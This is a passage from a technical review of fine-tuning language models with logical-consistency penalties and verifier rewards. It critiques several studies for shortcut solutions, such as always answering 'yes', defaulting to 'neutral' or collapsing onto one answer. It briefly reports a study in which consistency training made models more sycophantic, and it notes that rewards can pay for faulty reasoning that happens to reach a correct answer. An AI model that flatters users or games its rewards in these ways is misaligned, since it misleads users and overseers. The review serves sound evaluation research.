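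The cross-entropy model cannot serve as the missing control. Its F1 score was only 0.14 on the training entities, even though it had trained on facts about them. Macaw learned such facts easily when trained with cross-entropy, so something went wrong in the Llama run, perhaps because most of the labels were "no". The Llama result is weak evidence of what good training on the same labels would achieve.

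Perplexity rose by 19% to 28% with semantic loss and more than doubled in the cross-entropy run. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that fluency did not suffer with semantic loss, which is fair relative to cross-entropy, but the increase is not negligible. For Llama 3.1, they report a perplexity of exactly 78.22 both before and after training, which suggests that they did not measure the trained model separately.

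### Changing the wording of the question

The averages hide large differences between prompts, each of which asked the model to answer with a different pair of words. Training alternated between two prompts, presumably the first two in the table, so the last two test whether the training carries over to new wording.

| Training | Score | true/false | yes/no | correct/incorrect | right/wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
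| Negation | F1 on facts | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negation | Negation | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Implication | F1 on facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Implication | Negation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Implication | Reverse implication | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Combined | F1 on facts | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Combined | Negation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The facts the model learned from implication training carried over to all four prompts. But after training on the negation rule alone, the model's score on that rule fell from at least 0.92 to almost zero when the answer words changed.

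Even the perfect negation score with "yes" and "no" probably came from a shortcut. A model can satisfy the rule by answering "yes" to every ordinary statement and "no" to every negated one, without knowing which statements are true. On a separate set of 2,635 science statements, the same model with the same prompt answered "yes" 2,538 times and never answered "no". With the combined loss, the labels for known facts prevent this shortcut, which may be why the model followed the negation rule much better after the wording changed.

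The reverse implication scores are unreliable. For the model trained on implication, the score jumps from 0.07 with one prompt to 0.96 with another. It should barely change, because the model's F1 and negation scores barely change, and those two scores nearly determine how it answers negated statements. The formula printed in the paper also counts cases that satisfy the reversed rule as violations. The untrained 70B model's score of 0.91 is doubtful for the same reasons.

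### Transfer to other datasets

In a test based on ConceptNet, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with the combined loss on 1,227 rules about six broad categories: human, dog, cat, mammal, car and boat. They then tested it on 432 more specific entities within those categories. The F1 score was 0.72, compared with 0.21 for the untrained model and 0.47 with two examples in the prompt. The implication score rose from 0.63 without training to 0.80, and the negation score from 0.26 to 0.42.

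The test used only properties that the specific entity shares with its category, so a model could do well by giving the same answers for a poodle that it had learned for dogs. That transfer is useful, but it does not require the model to reason from "a poodle is a dog". The experiment also lacked a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts.

EntailmentBank, the source of the 2,635 science statements, is further from the training data. It arranges the statements into 302 trees of reasoning. In one, "melting is a kind of phase change" and "the ice melts" imply "the ice undergoes a phase change". Calanzone and colleagues counted how often the models trained on BeliefBank accepted all the premises of a step but not its conclusion. Averaged over two prompts, the model trained on implication was consistent on 98% of steps, while the consistency of the model without this training fell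 from 87% in the shallowest trees to about 60% in deeper ones.

However, every statement in this dataset is labelled true, so a model that always says "yes" is scored as perfectly consistent, whether or not it reasons validly. The model trained on implication came close to doing so. It answered "yes" to 2,557 statements and "no" to none under one prompt, and "true" to 2,441 under the other. The model trained on negation scored 99% with the yes/no prompt, where it almost always said "yes", but between 3% and 5% with the true/false prompt, where most of its answers were invalid. The combined model, which rejected more statements, scored about 69%, below the untrained model in the shallowest trees.

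### Reading a belief from a probability

Some of the apparent gains may come from learning the answer format. With the yes/no prompt, the untrained Llama 2 gave an invalid answer to 1,441 of the 2,635 science statements. The loss has a similar problem because it uses 1 − p as the probability that a statement is false, where p is the probability of "yes". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.1 and other words 0.6, the loss treats the statement as 70% likely to be false, although "yes" is three times as likely as "no". Raising the probability of "yes" might then correct a false belief, or it might only teach the model to answer in the expected words.

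The problem is worse when researchers read beliefs from ordinary text instead of direct questions. Richardson and colleagues point out that the next word's probability depends on how many other words would fit. After "A computer is not an", a small language model gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, even though the sentence is true. They therefore rescale each probability according to the number of plausible alternatives.

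Even after rescaling, recent models did poorly on simple rules. The Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models tested each did better than chance on between 16% and 23% of negation examples. On rules such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal", the smallest Gemma 3 model did better than chance on 79.7% of examples, and the largest on 45.2%.

Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that the larger models reason worse. Those models gave relatively more probability to the specific word, "dog", than to the general one, "mammal". That breaks the rule if each probability is treated as a belief, but it may only reflect how people usually describe a golden retriever. A penalty on these probabilities could improve the score by making "mammal" a more common continuation, without changing the model's answer when asked whether a golden retriever is a mammal.

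## Other rule penalties in language model fine-tuning

LoCo-LM holds each rule's antecedent fixed so that the model can't satisfy the rule vacuously by making the antecedent false. Li, Gupta and colleagues had earlier trained a BERT classifier with rules that let it change its predictions for either the antecedent or the consequent, and their published counts are enough to work out which one changed.

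### Symmetry and transitivity between answers

For any two sentences, the classifier answers "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Contradiction should be symmetric, so the first penalty compares c₁, the probability of "contradiction" for a pair, with c₂, the probability for the same pair in reverse order:

symmetry penalty = |log c₁ − log c₂|

If c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 0.2, the penalty is 1.39. It is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, whether both are 0.9 or both are 0.01.

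The second penalty covers four rules about three sentences. One is the entailment-and-contradiction rule used earlier to compare fuzzy logics, whose three parts have probabilities a, b and c. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the product R-implication:

transitivity penalty = max(0, log a + log b − log c)

For the values used earlier, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, this is 0.88.

The researchers first fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and a similar dataset, MultiNLI, then fine-tuned it again with the penalties. They counted violations on 100,000 new pairs and 100,000 new triples of image captions. The last two columns of the table show the global and conditional violation rates, in that order.

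| Second fine-tuning | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry broken | Transitivity broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90.3% | 84.0% | 19.3%, 59.7% | 4.5%, 15.2% |
| Symmetry penalty | 90.5% | 84.3% | 1.4%, 26.8% | 1.3%, 6.3% |
| Both penalties | 90.2% | 84.2% | 1.1%, 25.5% | 0.6%, 4.2% |

The penalties sharply reduced violations and hardly changed accuracy, but much of the reduction came from the classifier answering "contradiction" less often. In one run, the classifier trained without penalties gave that answer in at least one order for 26.8% of the caption pairs, compared with 5.3% for the classifier trained with both penalties. Symmetry violations fell about twelvefold, from 16.1% of pairs to 1.3%. The fivefold drop in "contradiction" answers accounts for more of this than the drop in the share of pairs with such an answer that violated symmetry, which fell from 60%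 to 24%.

The transitivity rules show the same pattern. Two of them only rule out one label, either contradiction or entailment, so "neutral" satisfies them. Their conditional violation rates fell from 9.0% to 1.8% and from 9.3% to 4.8%. The other two require a definite label, entailment or contradiction, and their conditional rates barely fell. For the rule in the formula above, violations fell from 1.8% to 0.2% of all triples, but only from 49.6% to 46.5% of the triples where the condition held.

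The share of "neutral" answers on one set of caption pairs rose from 60% to 84%. Many of the new neutral answers may be correct, because randomly chosen captions are usually unrelated, but they can't be checked without labels. Li, Gupta and colleagues note that without any labelled examples, the penalties can push every answer to "neutral", which satisfies every rule. They also had to keep the penalty weights small, because larger weights reduced accuracy. For the triples, the weight was 0.001 with all the labels and 0.000001 with 1% of them.

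The symmetry penalty alone cut the conditional rate for transitivity from 15.2% to 6.3%, although it did not include transitivity. This is one of the few signs that training on one rule improves consistency with another, but the shift towards "neutral" could also explain it.

### A semantic loss for text written token by token

BERT answers each question separately, so a penalty can treat the answers as independent. A text generator such as GPT-2 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Even computing the probability that a particular token comes tenth requires summing over every possible sequence of the first nine.

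Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, avoid this sum by looking only at the neighbourhood of one generated text:

1. The model writes a sample.
2. For each position, the method tries every possible token while keeping the rest of the sample fixed. It rescales the resulting probabilities so that they sum to 1.
3. It treats these probabilities as independent outputs and computes the ordinary semantic loss with a circuit.

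Suppose a model answers "Is it a cat?" and then "Is it an animal?", giving "yes, yes" and "no, no" a probability of 0.4 each and the two mixed answers 0.1 each. The rule "if it is a cat, it is an animal" then holds with probability 0.9. If the sample is "yes, yes", each "yes" has a probability of 0.8 given the other, and the method estimates 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. Other samples give estimates between 0.36 and 0.96, and the average over all samples is 0.80. Treating the two answers as independent would give 0.75.

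The researchers tested the loss on sudokus with ten empty cells and on the Warcraft maps.

| Measure | Labels predicted separately | With semantic loss | Labels predicted in sequence | With pseudo-semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudokus solved | 16.8% | 22.1% | 22.4% | 28.2% |
| Cheapest path found | 55.0% | 59.4% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Valid path found | 56.9% | 61.2% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

Predicting the path step by step increased the share of valid paths more than either penalty did, probably because the network had access to the point its path had reached. Adding the new penalty to this method made another 2.4% of paths valid and another 4.0% correct, so it did more than turn wrong invalid paths into wrong valid ones.

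The language model experiment used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and a rule against a list of slurs and swear words. Ahmed and colleagues added the penalty to SGEAT, an existing method that fine-tunes GPT-2 on the less toxic part of its own output. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. On the toxic subset of the benchmark, the average was 0.67 for the original model, 0.64 with SGEAT and 0.61 with SGEAT and the penalty together. Over the whole benchmark, SGEAT reduced the average from 0.12 to 0.07, and the penalty made no further difference. Perplexity rose from 24.5 to 25.9 with SGEAT and to 26.6 with both.

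In a smaller test, banning the listed words while the original GPT-2 was writing did not make its output less toxic. The fine-tuned model's toxicity score was about half the original's, so training had changed more than its use of those words. But most of that reduction may have come from SGEAT, which this test did not include on its own. The scores also measure toxicity, not how often the model used the listed words, so they provide little evidence of whether it followed the rule.

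### The case for training on self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that language model training should routinely score groups of related answers. They trace several familiar failures to scoring each answer alone. For example, a model might change its answer to a factual question because the user mentioned a wrong opinion. Each reply can look reasonable, and only comparing the two reveals the problem.

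Their general rule has the form "if the inputs are related in way R, the outputs must be related in way S". A consistency score φ is 0 when the rule holds and −1 when it fails, and training maximizes

ordinary objective + λ × average φ

This is a soft penalty with the sign reversed. They also describe a version that forbids violations and another based on Ganchev and colleagues' posterior regularization.

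In the example about the user's opinion, R is the statement that the two prompts ask the same question. Because R concerns only the prompts, the model cannot satisfy the rule vacuously by making R false, but it can still satisfy S by giving the same wrong answer or the same refusal to both prompts. Pres and colleagues acknowledge these degenerate solutions and recommend combining the consistency score with ordinary training or limiting how far the model may move from its starting point. They also cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

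Their most ambitious suggestion is that training a model on some consistency rules might make it respect others, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow new ones. They do not test this, but one of their examples would make a good test. After learning that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, a model should also reject statements that contradict this, without any training on those statements.

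### Causal graphs and a penalty that repeats the label

The figures in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* (Deshmukh and Gupta, 2026) do not support its conclusion that a semantic loss taught a small language model to reason about causal graphs.

They fine-tuned the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. In the main task, a text describes which things cause which, and the model must output "yes" or "no" to whether one thing causes another, directly or through a chain. A program extracts the causal graph from the text and computes the correct answer. The penalty is −log P("yes") if a causal path exists and −log P("no") otherwise.

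If the labels are correct, that is exactly the cross-entropy the model was already minimizing. The total loss is therefore

cross-entropy + λ × cross-entropy = (1 + λ) × cross-entropy

The weight λ rose from 0.05 to 0.30 during training, so the penalty multiplied the loss by between 1.05 and 1.30. The researchers used AdamW, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the loss by a slowly changing number should barely affect the steps.

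Yet they report a large effect. Without the penalty, the model answered "yes" to every question in all five of the main test sets. With it, the answers varied and average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 70.4%. Because the first model always answered "yes", its scores also reveal how often "no" was correct:

| Test set | Always "yes" | Always "no" | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chains | 100.0% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
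| Branching graphs | 2.0% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| Reversed arrows | 2.3% | 97.7% | 56.9% |
| Shuffled sentences | 0.2% | 99.9% | 69.7% |
| Longer names | 34.4% | 65.6% | 62.8% |
| Average of the five | 27.7% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Adversarial questions | 70.8% | 29.2% | 69.8% |

Always answering "no" would have scored 100 − 27.7 = 72.3% on average (72.2% if calculated from the separate rows), which is better than the trained model. Gemma scored 70.1% without fine-tuning. On each of the six test sets, either always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would have beaten the model trained with the penalty.

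Deshmukh and Gupta present the rise from 2.0% to 97.9% on branching graphs as evidence that the model learned complex structures. But the model answered "yes" to only 17 of the 10,000 questions about these graphs. They define collapse as giving the same answer more than 95% of the time, so by their own definition the model collapsed on this test set.

Deshmukh and Gupta use the adversarial questions, which include broken chains and irrelevant causes, to argue that the model reasons about structure. The precision and recall they report imply that the trained model answered "yes" to 83% of the questions where the correct answer was "yes" and to 62% of those where it was "no". The original Gemma's figures were 75% and 54%, so the gap was 21 points for both models. Fine-tuning made the model say "yes" more often but did not make it better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

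The researchers also tried fixed penalty weights. At a weight of 0.05, the model still collapsed, with 36.8% accuracy. At 0.1, it reached 81.8%, above the 72.3% for "no", but they rejected this version because it did poorly on branching graphs. Such large differences are hard to attribute to a penalty that only rescales the loss. Random variation between runs or an undocumented change in training seems more likely. Repeating each run several times and adding a control that multiplies the ordinary loss by 1.3 would help identify the cause.

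A second task concerns whether two variables are independent given others. The penalty, as stated, rewards "yes" when the variables are not separated in the graph. If the questions asked whether the variables are independent, as the task's definition suggests, the penalty favored answers that contradict the labels.

The study is a useful warning that fine-tuning can make a model give the same answer whatever the input, and that accuracy scores can hide this. It provides no evidence that a logical penalty teaches causal reasoning.

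### Testing for surface cues

A model can also vary its answers sensibly without applying the rule. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, designed a test that can detect this. Each problem gives facts and if-then rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and the model must decide whether a conclusion follows. The adjectives' meanings are irrelevant, so background knowledge doesn't help. The researchers constructed BERT parameters by hand that solve every such problem, which proves that the network is large enough to do so.

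They then generated training problems in two ways. In the "rules first" method, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out which conclusions followed. In the "labels first" method, they chose which statements would be true, then picked facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce every possible problem, and deduction works the same way in both. The table gives accuracy by the number of reasoning steps.

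| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Labels first, modified | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

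A network that had learned deduction would score well in every row. BERT had partly learned cues that depend on how the problems were generated. One cue is the number of rules, because adding rules can make more conclusions provable but never makes a provable conclusion unprovable. Among "rules first" problems with 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time.

To check that BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues balanced the data so that, for each number of rules up to 80, half the problems were true and half were false. The original network's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced problems. On the "labels first" problems, a network trained on balanced data reached 68.1% at six steps, compared with 57.3% for the original network.

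Removing all the cues this way is impractical. If 99.1% of the problems with a certain combination of features are true, balancing keeps only one true problem for each of the 0.9% that are false. That leaves 1.8% of the problems, so the researchers would need to generate about 56 times as many. Combining more features makes the imbalance worse.

A more recent model than BERT (2018) showed a related weakness. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts and tested it on what followed from them. In one test, the model learned that a fictional celebrity directed a certain film, then had to name the film's director. It scored near zero because it always chose names it had seen as answers in training. When the researchers instead put all the facts in the prompt, the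 same model answered almost perfectly.

They also built a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names and chose wrong answers that were true of some other category, so the model could not guess from familiar word pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning produced some correct reversals here, perhaps because other facts in the hierarchy supported them. Questions about a category remained difficult when its parent was the only known fact about it, regardless of how the model had learned. These questions are close to the invented-bird test that was missing for LoCo-LM.

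Lampinen and colleagues did not train with a rule penalty, and none of the studies above includes a comparable test of such a penalty on a current language model.

### Teaching consistency with generated examples

Lampinen and colleagues also had a language model write out reversals and other inferences from the training facts, then added these to the training data. This raised accuracy on the celebrity test from near zero to about the level reached with the facts in the prompt. The loss included only the rule's consequences, not the rule itself, much as LoCo-LM turns rules into labels by fixing their antecedents.

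In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use generated data to train a model to give the same answer to differently worded versions of a question. GPT-4 rewords each question in four ways and answers every version. It then shortens the answers to one or two words and, for each version, picks the best answer from the full list. The resulting question-answer pairs become ordinary training data for a smaller model, unlike the sentences that Minervini and Riedel generated for their penalty.

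They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then measured consistency with a classifier that judged whether the answers to reworded questions entailed each other. All the training questions in this table came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers.

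| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.216 |
| LoRA | 0.232 | 0.236 |
| LoRA with generated data | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.388 | 0.501 |
| Full fine-tuning with generated data | 0.421 | 0.531 |

Full fine-tuning without the generated data produced 84% of the total gain for Llama 2 and 90% for Llama 3. The generated data added about 0.03 in every case.

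The gains from full fine-tuning carried over to three question sets the models had not trained on, HotpotQA, CommonsenseQA and AmbigQA. The gains from LoRA hardly carried over, with consistency on those sets falling slightly for Llama 2 and rising slightly for Llama 3. The researchers tested adversarial versions of the TruthfulQA questions only with LoRA, and entailment did not improve, going from 0.375 before training to 0.371 after.

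Fine-tuning may only have taught the models a shorter or more uniform style, which would make their answers easier to match. Raj and colleagues checked for this by having people mark Llama 2's answers, but only for the LoRA versions. The share of pairs in which both answers were correct rose from 32.6% to 34.7%, so at least a small part of the LoRA models' improvement was real. The same check would have been more informative on the fully fine-tuned models, which had larger gains and better transfer. Fine-tuning also reduced scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and full fine-tuning generally affected other abilities more than LoRA did.

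### A checker's verdict as a reward

A penalty needs a formula with a usable gradient. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, so any program that can check a response can supply the training signal. In the commonly used method GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same question and a program scores each one. The advantage of a response is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

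Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of four responses pass the check and score 1 while the others score 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four pass or all four fail, the advantages are all zero and the question provides no training signal.

The simplest rule-based rewards check only the final answer and the format, so they can reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) translated the steps of language models' reasoning into formal logic and found that a checker disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with correct answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong answers. Translation errors may account for some of these failures, but 39.3% is high enough to explain the interest in checking steps.

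In their own method, the model writes a step in ordinary language, then a short program that tests it, and reads the program's output before continuing. The reward formula scores the final answer, the format, the number of program calls and serious failures such as endless repetition. It contains no term for whether a step passed, so the test result affects the model only as text it reads. The researchers nevertheless describe the method as penalizing faulty steps.

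Cao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. As a control, they trained a version on the same problems without the formal steps. The averages cover six benchmarks in logic, mathematics and general science.

| Training | Without formal steps | With formal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 36.3% | 49.8% |
| Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 51.9% |

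Most of the 14.9-point advantage after reinforcement learning was already present after supervised training. The benchmarks differ from the training collections, so the habit of writing and running such programs did transfer. But the programs also ran during the tests, so the comparison does not show that the model learned to reason more validly on its own. Some of the gain may have come from using code to calculate. An earlier version required an explicit verdict for every step, which lowered mathematics scores because the model would test whether A + B equals C instead of adding the numbers. The final version makes checking optional.

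Other methods do include the verdict in the reward. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model lists each step's conclusion, the earlier steps it depends on and the logical rule it uses. A prover checks each step separately, and the response earns a high reward if every step passes. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) uses verification to decide which conclusions count as established and which actions receive credit for the outcome.

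Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, provide the most useful controls. Their problems ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. The model argues for each possibility in a separate passage and tries to prove the statement and its negation in the proof-checking language Lean. Each passage has its own reward, based on whether its conclusion is right, whether any proof passes and whether it agrees with the final answer. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B on 1,700 questions from six benchmarks:

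| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problems in ordinary language | 80.7% |
| Problems translated into Lean | 90.0% |
| Translated, trained with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translated, trained with rewards for answer and format | 92.7% |
| Translated, with path and proof rewards added | 93.7% |
| Full system, which also repairs failed proofs during the test | 96.5% |

The largest gain came from translating the problems, before any reinforcement learning. Random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, then produced more than half the improvement of the most detailed rewards. Rewarding correct answers gained 0.8 points more than random rewards, or about 13 questions, and adding the path and proof rewards gained another point. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

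The content of the rewards did matter in another test. When Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for the passage arguing that a statement is true and the passage arguing that it is false, accuracy fell to 72.8%. Misdirected rewards can thus lower accuracy far more than well-directed ones raise it, at least for a model that already answers nine questions in ten correctly.

The evidence of transfer is weaker, because the main results do not separate benchmarks used in training from new ones. On a separate test set arranged by logical complexity, the full system matched or beat the other methods at every level, but all the methods became less accurate as the problems grew more complex. That ranking also includes the benefit of repairing proofs during the test, so it does not isolate what the model learned from the rewards.
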